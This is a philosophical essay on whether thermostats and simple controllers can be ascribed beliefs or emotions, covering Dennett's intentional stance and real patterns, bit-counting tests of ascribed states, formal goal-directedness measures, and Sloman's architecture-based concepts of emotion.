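Dennett then gives the thermostat more ways to learn about the temperature. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler's fuel, buy the fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

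Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. The original thermostat would work the same way if we moved it to a water tank, but the enriched version would detect the change and respond to it. There are fewer and fewer ways to interpret its internal states, until in practice (though never in principle) only one remains. At that point, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He finds "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world. The differences are of degree, but they are so great that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works.

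In later work, Dennett applied what he called the "sorta" operator to devices at the simple end of this range, which sorta believe and sorta want. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he uses quotation marks in a similar way. He calls thermostats "simple pseudoagents" and asks whether an amoeba heading for food is seeking it or only "seeking" it. He thinks we don't need to decide, since its behaviour is predictable either way.

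Dennett is equally reluctant to say where sentience, supposedly the lowest grade of consciousness, begins. Thermostats, fuel gauges and photographic film are all sensitive, but most people think that sentience requires sensitivity plus some further factor, *x*. Dennett proposes to examine increasingly sophisticated kinds of sensitivity and look for *x*. He warns that we may never find it, in which case we may have to give up the idea that sentience is a special category.

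Times Higher Education's *Towering inference*, a review of the book, welcomes Dennett's suggestion that sentience comes in degrees. But the reviewer objects that Dennett ranks creatures by how well they solve problems, and that how much they feel can vary separately. A small child or a skier absorbed in the moment may feel a great deal while reflecting very little. The same doubt applies to the enriched thermostat. Dennett's additions make it better informed and more versatile, and they settle what its beliefs are about, but none of them obviously gives it any feeling about the cold.

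### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Dennett argues that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but "the facts about the success or failure of the stance" are perfectly objective. He is responding to the worry that if a thermostat has beliefs only from a certain point of view, they exist only in the eye of the beholder. He admits that his earlier writing sometimes invited this reading.

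Dennett tests the reply on an example he credits to Robert Nozick. In it, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do particle by particle, so we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can foresee the exact movements of a stockbroker's finger as he telephones an order for 500 shares. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded the same way. Dennett argues that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern.

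In a second story, a human and a Martian compete to predict what will happen after a phone call. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, repeats that her husband will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after a vast calculation, which has to include the car slowing down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction, and her success would look like magic to a Martian without the intentional stance.

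The reply works well for people. With thermostats, the Martian would also miss a pattern, since a candle, a hairdryer and a sunny afternoon can all make thermostats of quite different construction turn the heating off. But an engineer can describe that pattern as "off above 21 °C", without mentioning beliefs. Dennett says that the patterns in human behaviour are visible *only* from the intentional stance. He can't say this of the thermostat, and he concedes that the intentional interpretation of it is a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with little mechanical aptitude.

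The intentional stance predicts the thermostat correctly whoever the observer is, but whether it predicts *better* than the alternatives depends on which alternatives the observer has, and a child has fewer than an engineer. Dennett needs the comparison because he excluded the lectern on the ground that we learn nothing new by taking the stance toward it. He could reply that the stance's usefulness to a particular observer is still a matter of fact, just as it is a fact that a ladder is long enough for one person and too short for another. That seems right, but it makes the thermostat's status as a believer depend on the observer in a way that the stockbroker's does not. Dennett would do better with a measure that does not depend on what the observer knows, such as how much an ascription shortens the description of the data.

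### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with most of Dennett's theory but wanted it to exclude thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. He thinks it isn't enough to answer that we often don't know the chemistry, or that we may look at the animal however we please.

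Bennett answers that explaining behavior by thoughts and wants can group together episodes that chemistry would leave unrelated. When an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, no single chemical process is common to all those occasions. But each time, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. Bennett's "unity condition" allows us to use the concepts of thought and want only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes.

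Bennett contrasts this animal with one that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, and this explains all the facts. Saying that the animal wants food and thinks it is nearby does not unify them any further. The same is true of a thermostat, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. Bennett accepts that the justification for ascribing thoughts is a matter of degree, but he points out that things can still "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". He has no prejudice against artefacts and would judge a complicated enough machine by the same rule.

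Dennett could borrow McCarthy's point that we can ascribe the same beliefs to thermostats built in quite different ways, which gives them some unity as a class. But the rule "on below 19 °C, off above 21 °C" also covers them all without mentioning beliefs, so the earlier difficulty remains.

Dennett has a better answer in the enriched thermostat, which meets Bennett's unity condition. It can respond to shivering occupants, a spoken complaint and the news that it is in Winnipeg, and it can start the boiler and order fuel. These different kinds of stimulus and movement belong together only because they all concern keeping the room warm. If we remove these abilities one at a time, the unity declines gradually, and Bennett gives no point at which it reaches zero. Dennett can therefore accept the unity condition as an account of what increases along his continuum and still count the simple thermostat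 as the faintest case.

McCarthy thought Dennett was too strict because he ascribed beliefs only as part of a complete structure of beliefs and goals. McCarthy wrote that insisting on this to win over sceptics is like starting the number system at 2.

The disagreement about the thermostat may then be largely about where to set the threshold for ascribing mental states. A practical advantage of Bennett's position is that it specifies what evidence would justify a richer description. An ascription of fear, for example, would need causes that have little in common except danger, and responses that have little in common except protection. A dog that hides under the bed in a thunderstorm, bolts from fireworks and presses against its owner at the vet's meets this standard. The alarm controller would fail it even if an engineer set the alarm to be triggered by a gas leak or an overheating pump as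 well as a failed flame, because it would still respond to all of them with the same fixed routine.

### Can the stance extend to emotion?

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett lists fear among the states that functionalists define by what they do. But he attributes emotions less freely than beliefs. He counts self-replicating molecules as intentional systems, yet says our molecular ancestors waited, ready to act, but not "hopefully or resolutely or intently". He also questions whether a chess computer really cares about winning, and suggests that all real goals ultimately come from the predicament of a living thing that protects itself.

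The theory itself provides a reason for the difference. To predict an agent from the intentional stance, we must assume it is fairly smart, because a stupid agent might do anything. We start by supposing it is perfectly rational and then lower our expectations as the facts require. Many emotions interrupt or distort rational action. Suppose a man believes flying is safe, wants to attend his sister's wedding and has a ticket. From the intentional stance, we would predict that he will board the plane. But if he is terrified of flying, he may turn back at the gate.

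We could bring him within the theory by treating his fear as a pattern in his desires and priorities. At the gate, his desire to get away suddenly outweighs his desire to see his sister, and he pays attention to every noise from the engines. Given those changes, a rational agent would turn back, so the intentional stance predicts his behavior again. The word "fear" adds information about which desires change together, what sets them off and how long they take to settle. This approach fits McCarthy's remark that we can predict some human malfunctions from a stubborn subgoal. It also keeps emotion stance-relative in the same way as belief, since the pattern is in states that we ascribe from the intentional stance.

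The other way is to add a fourth strategy, which we could call the affective stance. We would treat the man as someone who can be frightened, soothed or offended, and predict what he will do directly from how frightened people behave. This covers behavior that the other approach handles awkwardly. For example, the man may snap at a stranger who asks him the time, although this serves none of his desires.

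The affective stance, however, has no principle for generating predictions that is as general as the intentional stance's assumption of rationality. In *Get Real*, Dennett insists that we predict people by working out what it would be rational for them to do, not by consulting a memorised stock of psychological laws, which is why we can always make new predictions. One candidate principle for the affective stance is that emotions should fit their objects, so that fear fits danger and anger fits insult. But this helps us predict when an emotion will occur much more than what the person will do next. Without a better principle, the affective stance may be little more than a list of observations about how people behave when they feel particular emotions.

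Neither approach gives a reason to attribute emotions to the simple thermostat. It has only one desire, so its priorities cannot shift, and nothing resembling fear ever makes it act against that desire. The rate-sensing thermostat raises its output when the room warms too slowly, but any calm agent that wanted to reach 20 °C on schedule would do the same.

When the alarm controller's fault clears after a minute, an agent that believed the danger was over and wanted a warm house would turn the heating back on, but the controller keeps it off for another 59 minutes. On the first approach, we can say that the fault temporarily put safety ahead of comfort. From the affective stance, we can say that the controller has had a fright and needs time to recover. Either description would lead a householder without the manual to expect a slow return to normal.

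But thinking of the controller as frightened also leads to predictions that fail. A nervous animal might react more strongly to a second fright, or react to a smaller provocation, whereas the controller repeats the same routine after a second fault. The idea of a fright also gives no reason to expect recovery to take exactly an hour. That figure is in the manual, and a person who has read the manual can predict everything from the design stance.

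### Dennett on pain

When Dennett discussed an affective state at length, he chose pain and focused mostly on mechanisms. In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, Dennett (1978) imagines trying to satisfy a sceptic by writing a pain program. At first the program only describes the effects of dropping an anvil on someone's foot. He then makes it the control system of a robot that trembles, whimpers and says where it hurts. The sceptic is still unconvinced, so Dennett turns to physiology to find out what such a robot would have to contain.

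The version in Dennett's collection *Brainstorms* includes a flow chart of the human pain system. Signals from an injury follow two routes. One runs through older parts of the brain and makes pain aversive, while the other runs to the cortex and lets us sense where the pain is and what it is like. The chart also shows effects on memory, belief and desire, and an arrow labelled "noise" for the way pain interferes with clear thinking.

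The two routes help to explain a strange fact about morphine. Patients who take it after their pain has begun often report that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. Dennett uses these reports against two things that most people believe about pain:

1. If you believe that you are in pain, then you are in pain.
2. Pain is always awful.

If pain is always awful and people can't be wrong about being in pain, then anyone who believes they are in pain is undergoing something awful. Some patients given morphine believe they are in pain but aren't undergoing anything awful, so at least one of the two claims must be given up. Someone could keep both claims by denying that the patients really believe what they say, but then none of us could be sure what we believe about our own pain. Dennett concludes that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent. He would give up the idea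 that pain has any essential features and let "pain" refer to whatever brain states scientists find that normally produce the normal effects of pain.

Dennett titled his paper "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" because he thinks nothing, computer or otherwise, can satisfy everything we believe about pain. He says that any adequate theory of pain must include normal human beings, since they obviously feel it, but it need not include robots. He still thinks that an engineer could in principle build a robot that fitted a good physiological theory of pain, and that by then our intuitions would probably have changed enough for us to accept that the robot felt pain.

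Dennett later took a similar view of a real robot, Cog, a humanoid at MIT. Cog was to have sensors for touch and "pain", a word he put in quotation marks "for the squeamish". Dennett thought that if Cog could find a thorn in its finger, recognise it as something bad, and be moved to pull it out, it would be hard to persuade its engineers that something was still missing.

Pain is not an emotion, and the concept of fear might be more coherent, but it seems open to a similar conflict. Many people think that fear must be felt, and many also think that someone can be afraid of commitment for years without knowing it. If the concept of fear is also incoherent, a critic cannot refute the liberal view just by pointing out that a machine lacks something fear supposedly requires. The incoherence would not support attributing fear to a thermostat either. Dennett replaces the ordinary concept of pain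 with a detailed theory of how pain works in us, and a simple thermostat has almost none of the parts in his chart, such as reasoning that the noise could disturb.

Dennett's flow chart belongs to the design stance, which Sloman prefers for emotion in general. To account for the morphine patients, Dennett had to ask how the system is built, because assuming that the patients were rational would not have told him that pain can be intense without being awful.

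### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers has recently proposed a weaker form of Dennett's view to discuss language models. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. To quasi-believe something, a system need only be "behaviorally interpretable" as believing it, according to his definition as quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025).

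Chalmers notes that most philosophers don't think being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. His definition lets them discuss what a language model quasi-believes without first settling whether it believes anything. He had left room for this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes to interpret AI systems by ascribing attitudes such as belief and desire "or generalizations thereof". In the abstract for a 2026 lecture, he calls the models "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

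Saying that a thermostat "sorta" believes the room is cold places it low on a scale that leads up to us. Attributing a quasi-belief to it, as we can to people too, leaves open whether it is on that scale at all.

Chalmers's definition covers belief and desire, but we could define quasi-fear the same way, as being behaviourally interpretable as afraid. The alarm controller might then have quasi-fear, without our having to claim that it was really frightened. We would still need to know what makes behaviour interpretable as fear. For belief and desire, Dennett answers that the behaviour must make sense as a rational agent's. For fear, the criteria we have are the shifting priorities and the list of things frightened people do, and the controller does only some of those things.

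## Testing whether an ascribed emotion is a real pattern

A child may find it helpful to call a thermostat distressed when an engineer does not, so a good test of the ascription should not depend on what either of them knows. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defines a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them one by one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Dennett used this test to defend the reality of beliefs. Applying it to emotions goes beyond his argument, but nothing in the test rules them out, since it concerns only how well an ascription organises the data.

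Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract objects rather than physical parts. But such objects are easy to invent. "Dennett's lost sock center", for example, is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost. It has an exact location but no use. A thermostat's distress could turn out to be a useful abstraction, like a centre of gravity, or a useless one, like the lost sock center.

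### Noisy bars and moving gliders

Dennett illustrates the test with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black bars. It also spoiled some of the dots at random, more in some pictures than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A nearly clean picture can be sent in a much shorter message that gives the rule for the bars and lists the dots that break it. The bars are therefore a real pattern in that picture, despite the errors. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions that describing the bars doesn't shorten the message, and Dennett declines to say that the pattern is still there.

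He does count the bars as real when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but whether they pass the test depends on how the message lists the exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, so listing the 225 wrong dots one at a time would take about 2,200 bits, far more than the 900-bit plain list. An ideal code uses the fact that most dots are right, and needs only −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits per dot. The whole picture then takes about 730 bits, plus a few for the rule, so the bars pass by a small margin.

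Dennett argues that naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter would be cheating, because a general system would need a name for every possible picture, and those names would be 900 bits long. A word like "distressed" is likewise short only because its definition is somewhere else. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) accounts for this in the usual way, by adding the length of the model to the length of whatever data the model leaves unexplained.

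Dennett's other illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. No cell moves, but a group of five "on" cells called a glider keeps re-forming a little further along the diagonal. People who watch the grid soon predict what gliders will do without calculating each cell, though they can be wrong because stray debris can break a glider.

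An arrangement of about ten trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. To predict its next move from the cells, someone would have to follow trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one.

A thermostat built out of gliders would give an equally large saving, and "it is distressed, so it will call for heat" would save nearly as much as "it is below 19 °C, so it will call for heat". Being shorter than the raw list is therefore too weak a test. Taken literally, Dennett's definition makes "distressed from 6:10 to 6:50" a real pattern in an ordinary thermostat's log, because the phrase is shorter than forty separate entries. But "heating on from 6:10 to 6:50" is just as short and describes the same pattern. To show that the emotion is something more, one would have to show that ascribing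 it saves bits over the best description that leaves it out. This is stricter than Dennett's requirement and closer to McCarthy's rule of economy.

### A constructed example: one day's log

In this invented example, a log records a heating system's state once a minute for a day, which makes 1,440 entries. Identifying one minute takes log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits.

The simple thermostat's log records the room's temperature and whether the heater is on. Listing the heater's state for every minute of the day would take 1,440 bits, but every entry can be worked out from the temperatures, the switching rule and one bit for the heater's state at midnight. Adding a "distress" variable makes the description longer without improving its predictions. The same is true of "frustration" in the rate-sensing thermostat, since the temperatures also show how fast the room is warming.

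For the alarm controller, suppose that the log records the gas valve, the pump and whether the controller is following the household's timer, but not the faults themselves. Each fault changes all three for an hour. A description that treats them separately needs three start times and three end times for each fault, which takes 3 × 2 × 10.5, or about 63 bits. A description can instead posit a hidden state, "alarmed", in which the valve is shut, the pump runs and the timer has no effect. Each fault then needs only one start time and one end time, or about 21 bits. Specifying what the hidden state does takes additional bits, say 100, but only once.

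| Faults in the day | Three functions listed separately | One alarmed state, including the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 bits | 121 bits |
| 2 | 126 bits | 142 bits |
| 3 | 189 bits | 163 bits |
| 10 | 630 bits | 310 bits |

Including the hidden state makes the description shorter from the third fault onward, and after ten faults it saves 320 bits. Suppose the pump sometimes stops a few minutes before the valve reopens, so that this description gets some of the sixty switching times wrong. Correcting each one takes about 16 bits, 6 to identify it and 10.5 to give the right minute, so the description could get about nineteen wrong and still be shorter than the one without the hidden state.

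So far, alarm passes and distress fails, partly because of what the log contains. If the log also recorded faults, the rule "for an hour after any fault, shut the valve, run the pump and ignore the timer" would determine all three columns. Nobody would need to give any times, and "alarmed" would be shorthand for "within an hour of a fault".

If the thermostat's log omits temperatures and the thermostat runs a burner, a pump and a fan together, each period of heating again involves three start times and three end times. Positing a hidden state, which one might call "wanting heat", shortens the description of each period from 63 bits to 21. A thermostat can therefore pass the test in the same way as the alarm controller. Passing shows that several recorded effects occur together as if they had one unrecorded cause, but it doesn't show why anyone should call that cause an emotion.

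### Rival ascriptions

Dennett also argues that two observers can settle on different real patterns in the same data. Jones sees plain bars and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each prediction. If they bet on the next dot, both do better than chance and get rich. Brown may insist that his pattern is more real, but Jones can cite his winnings as evidence for his own.

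Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline, but Brown's predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's does not. Over the long run, each account is right in some of the cases where they differ, and neither man can find a way to improve his account by studying his errors. If Ella does kill herself, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he had allowed for, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs. Donald Davidson had thought such differences harmless, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, but Dennett calls the comparison flawed because rival accounts of a person can lead to substantially different predictions.

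Davidson's comparison fits simple controllers better. Ella's interpreters can keep disagreeing because both fail to predict so much of what she does. The alarm controller does the same thing after every fault, so an account of it that makes mistakes is worse than one that makes none. The accounts that make no mistakes all make the same predictions.

Suppose a fault clears after one minute and the gas stays off for another 59. One observer thinks the controller still believes, wrongly, that there is a fault. Another thinks it knows the fault is over but is still shaken. Each account uses one hidden state with a start and an end, so each takes 21 bits per fault, and no entry in the log could be evidence for one over the other. The observers still disagree about whether the controller is making a mistake or having an emotion during those 59 minutes. In a footnote, Dennett mentions a similar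 case, in which two people agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which machine it really is.

### Every system has an interpretation

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical answer to a version of the question of how far this freedom extends. In its setup, a theorist knows how a robot would respond to any series of inputs but nothing about its insides. The theorist invents an environment that sends the robot inputs and reacts to its outputs. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the robot cannot detect. This environment represents the world the robot supposedly believes it is in, which need not resemble its real surroundings. The robot's supposed goal is for the success signal to occur at least once. If no other behaviour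 would make that more likely in the invented environment, the theorist can consistently treat the robot as having those beliefs and that goal.

Every system passes this test, because the theorist can always invent an environment in which no behaviour achieves the goal, and the robot's behaviour is then as good as any other. A stricter test could require an environment in which the robot's behaviour is the only best one, so that the beliefs and the goal together specify exactly what it will do. The systems that pass this stricter test are exactly the deterministic ones.

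*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a companion paper, gives the proof. A system that acts partly at random is a mixture of other possible behaviours, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of those behaviours must do at least as well as the average, so the random system is never uniquely the best. For a deterministic system, the theorist invents a world in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour leads to "doom", a condition where success is impossible.

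The construction ascribes strange beliefs to the simple thermostat: that any temperature may come next, that each minute brings a small chance of success, and that breaking its three-part rule even once will end that chance for ever. Given those beliefs, following the rule is the only rational course. Someone could add that the thermostat turns the heating on out of dread and still never predict its behaviour wrongly. The same construction works for a doorbell or a lift.

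Being interpretable as having beliefs and goals therefore cannot distinguish thermostats from anything else. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They admit that their framework gives no way to tell which permissible interpretation is better, and suspect the answer lies in limits on what a system can remember or compute. Such limits do change the result. For example, a driver who must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember passing the first does best by tossing a coin at each. Random behaviour can therefore be uniquely best among drivers without memory.

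Counting bits shows more directly that the thermostat's dread is not a real pattern. To say what would bring doom, the theorist has to write out the whole switching rule and then add the doom, so the description must be longer than the rule alone.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer chooses a range of acceptable conditions. If the system can keep conditions within that range, the observer can interpret each of its internal states as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions that may occur with that state while the system succeeds. The theorem shows that these beliefs change consistently as new information comes in.

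In the simple thermostat, the heating may be on at any temperature up to 21 °C and off at any temperature down to 19 °C. On Virgo and colleagues' account, the thermostat therefore believes that the room is no warmer than 21 °C when the heating is on, and no colder than 19 °C when it is off. It never believes that the room is too cold. Their definition requires a good regulator always to believe that its goal is satisfied. If the observer counts 18 °C to 22 °C as acceptable and the temperature stays in that range, the thermostat is permanently satisfied. On McCarthy's account, the same thermostat has an unmet goal at 18.5 °C. An observer who bases emotions on met and unmet goals could therefore choose to call it contented or discontented at that temperature.

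Virgo and colleagues accept that some interpretations are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it has one unchanging belief. A detective's beliefs change as the clues come in, and many systems of interest fall between the two. They hold that the observer chooses the interpretation, but the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system.

### Weighing agents against devices

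An earlier proposal had tried to do what McGregor and colleagues' framework cannot, which is to compare descriptions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system in two ways. A device description links inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description names a goal and supposes that the system mostly does what would achieve it. Giving each kind an even chance at the start, they apply Bayes' rule:

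P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the descriptions of that kind. In the most general version, a description that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Comparing probabilities is then much the same as comparing lengths.

One experiment compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the last move and on what was in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wanted one of the balloons. The device description scored better by about 28 bits when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and it also scored better when the triangle turned at each wall. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description scored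 better by about 10 bits. It still scored better when the triangle took 66 steps to make a 36-step journey.

Orseau and colleagues did not run the method on a thermostat, but they discuss one informally and place it on a "knife edge". The descriptions "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. If they also do equally well, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. This would mean that an observer had no reason to prefer either description, rather than that the thermostat was half an agent.

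None of their descriptions mentions emotion. The closest case is a triangle that heads for one balloon, then switches to another. For the same path, the device description does better by about 40 bits if the agent descriptions allow only one goal per journey, but the agent description does better by about 49 bits if they allow the goal to change. Similarly, the alarm controller looks like an agent that puts safety ahead of comfort for an hour if the observer's set of descriptions includes agents whose priorities shift.

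The result also depends on the language the observer uses for the descriptions. The shortest descriptions of anything in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That difference hardly matters when describing a human lifetime of behaviour, but for a device whose whole rule fits on three lines, the translator may be longer than everything else put together. If the alarm controller's rule took 500 bits to state in another language, instead of the assumed 100, the description with the hidden state would be longer after ten faults, at 710 bits to 630, and would become shorter only at the twelfth.

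Later work has changed the comparison but still requires these choices. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better than chance we can predict a system by supposing that it has a certain goal. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, supposing that it wants the cheese improves on a coin toss by about 0.28 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. But any deterministic system gets the highest possible score if its goal can simply be to do what it does, which is the same problem as the thermostat's dread of doom. To avoid this, they measure goals over other variables, which the investigator has to choose, such as the temperature of the room instead of the position of the switch.

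Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a thermostat is an agent always depends on choices such as where to draw its boundary and which goals to take seriously. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C could have the goal of outputting 20 °C. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness Is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They deny that any score of goal-directedness is an objective measure of the system, because it shows only how well the system fits a particular formal model. They argue this partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

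Their point about specific goals is a particular problem for emotions that have objects. If the alarm controller is afraid, it should be afraid of something, but the log fits fear of fire, of a gas leak or of damage to the boiler equally well. Their broader conclusion seems too strong, because once someone has fixed the log, the variables and the language, nobody can choose how many bits a description saves. The score depends on a point of view, but an observer who wants the thermostat to be distressed still can't make the word "distressed" save any bits in describing the temperature log.

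### A degree of reality, or only of usefulness?

On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if it saves any bits at all. He doesn't say that larger savings make a pattern more real, so that a state that saves 320 bits is more real than one that saves 30. Brown boasts that his pattern is more real, but Dennett doesn't make that claim himself. When asked whether his view is a kind of realism or treats beliefs merely as useful instruments, Dennett leaves the label to anyone who still finds it helpful.

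The number of bits saved by including a hidden state is a poor measure of how alarmed the alarm controller is. After one fault, including the state makes the description longer, and after ten it saves 320 bits, but the controller is in exactly the same state each time. If the next nine days are like the first, the saving grows to 4,100 bits, although the controller is no more alarmed. Connecting a buzzer and a warning light, and recording both, would increase the saving again. Similarly, a person who has been terrified only once may have been very frightened, even though mentioning it would save few bits in a description of her life.

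The savings are better understood as evidence that the state is real. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly concludes from Dennett's criterion that if describing a system as an agent is useful, that is at least good evidence that it is one. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may just mean that someone measured the wrong variables. On this reading, ten faults give us a better reason than one to think that the controller has a single state with three effects, but they don't make that state any more real.

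But the evidence can mislead, because two alarm controllers with different mechanisms can produce identical logs. In one, a fault starts a single one-hour timer that controls the valve, the pump and the response to the household's settings. In the other, the fault starts three separate one-hour timers, one for each. Positing a hidden alarm state shortens the description of both logs by the same number of bits. Dennett would be content to use the state to describe both controllers, since he argues that it can be rational to ignore how a pattern arose and use the simplest description. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the brain. If the same standard applied to alarm, only the first controller could have the state.

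A technician could tell the controllers apart by resetting one timer during an alarm. In the first controller, everything would return to normal at once. In the second, the pump might stop while the gas stayed off.

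## Sloman's architecture-based concepts of emotion

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher in the University of Birmingham's School of Computer Science, argues that mental words presuppose an architecture, meaning a set of interacting parts and what each contributes to the whole. He thinks questions about emotion are about how a system's parts work together, which a log of its behavior cannot show. In his view, we should ask which states a system's design can support instead of whether it has emotions.

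### Words that presuppose a design

Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, compares mental words with the vocabulary of operating systems. An engineer can ask how many priority levels an operating system gives to interrupts, the signals that make it switch tasks. The question does not apply to systems that run each program to the end before starting the next, because they have no interrupts to rank.

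Similarly, a newborn baby probably cannot feel humiliated, because it lacks the required mechanisms. Sloman also suggests that a baby without the mechanisms for what we normally call suffering may be unable to suffer, or even to be contented. He admits that some readers will find this obnoxious.

An architecture-based concept is a mental concept defined by the states that a given design can support. Sloman (2001) argues in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* that such concepts would make "is it in an emotional state?" a factual question. The answer would depend on whether the organism or machine has an architecture that can support the state, and whether its parts are currently in the conditions that make up the state.

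The everyday word "emotion" is too unclear to settle which creatures have emotions. Some people count surprise as an emotion, while others call it merely the discovery that an expectation was wrong. Some say love is an emotion but agree that they love their families even when they are not feeling emotional. Sloman calls emotion a cluster concept, meaning that it refers to an ill-defined collection of capabilities. If no subset of them is necessary or sufficient, there may be no answer to whether a creature with only some of them has emotions.

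This differs from the vagueness of a word like "tall". Height varies smoothly, but Sloman argues that many capabilities arrive in separate steps, since a working program cannot contain half of a conditional instruction. Many such steps separate a microbe from a person, and nobody has had a reason to decide which of them matter for the word "emotion". People can decide differently for different purposes, just as mathematicians find it useful to count a circle as an ellipse and wheel-makers do not.

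He therefore recommends replacing one unanswerable question with several precise ones. For example, researchers could define many types of pain by the mechanisms each requires, then find out whether newborns can have type P5 or type P27, instead of debating whether a newborn can feel pain.

A programmer can create a variable called "fear" that goes up when something approaches and makes a robot's face change, but the label does not give the program the right architecture for fear. Sloman calls such a model shallow because it links inputs to outputs simply. He compares this to defining salt by how it looks and behaves in various tests instead of by its atomic structure. He does not object to shallow models in games or teaching, and he wrote one himself in which simulated robots are glum, surprised, neutral or happy.

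### Needs, functions and desire-like states

The 2005 chapter by Sloman and colleagues starts from concepts general enough to cover artificial systems and very simple organisms. The most basic is need, meaning a necessary condition for some outcome. A plant needs water to stay alive, without having to want it or know that it is short of water. In the same sense, a boiler needs water in its pipes to avoid overheating.

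Something has a function if it serves a need, but some functions are more trivial than others. Sloman and colleagues rank functions by how many counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened in other circumstances) hold for them. Suppose a stone happens to shade a seedling on one hot afternoon. Its function is trivial because it would not have helped if the sun had been lower or the seedling a little to the left. Roots that grow towards moisture have a nontrivial function because, within limits, they would have helped the plant wherever the water had been. The ranking does not depend on how the stone or the roots came to be there.

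Some parts of a system have the function of detecting things. A need sensor registers an unmet need and prompts the system to act on it. A fact sensor registers how things are but does not prompt any action. Under direct control, a need sensor triggers an action on its own. For example, an animal short of water starts to move. Under mediated control, the action also depends on fact sensors, so the animal moves towards a place where it detects damp.

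This leads to a distinction between desire-like and belief-like states. The function of a desire-like state is to get the system to change something or keep it as it is, while the function of a belief-like state is to supply information that helps desire-like states do so. Neither requires language or concepts. Affect, on this account, consists roughly of the desire-like states.

When the room is at 18 °C, the simple thermostat's switch closes and starts the heating. This resembles direct control by a need sensor, so the state that closes the switch is desire-like. Whether the thermostat also has a belief-like state depends on how it is built. The old mechanical design has a single coil and no separate part that carries information about the room. An electronic thermostat may store the set point and the temperature as two numbers and compare them, in which case the stored temperature is belief-like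 and the set point is desire-like. McCarthy ascribed the same three beliefs to both kinds of thermostat because they behave alike, but they differ on an architecture-based account.

It is less clear whose need the thermostat serves. The thermostat does not need a warm room, but the people in the house do. The house also needs some heat, because its water pipes may burst if they freeze. A frost thermostat set to 5 °C would serve that need, while a set point of 20 °C serves only the occupants. If an affective state has to serve the needs of the system that has it, the thermostat lacks affect, though the house and its occupants together might have some. The account supports little more than calling the thermostat's state "affect-like".

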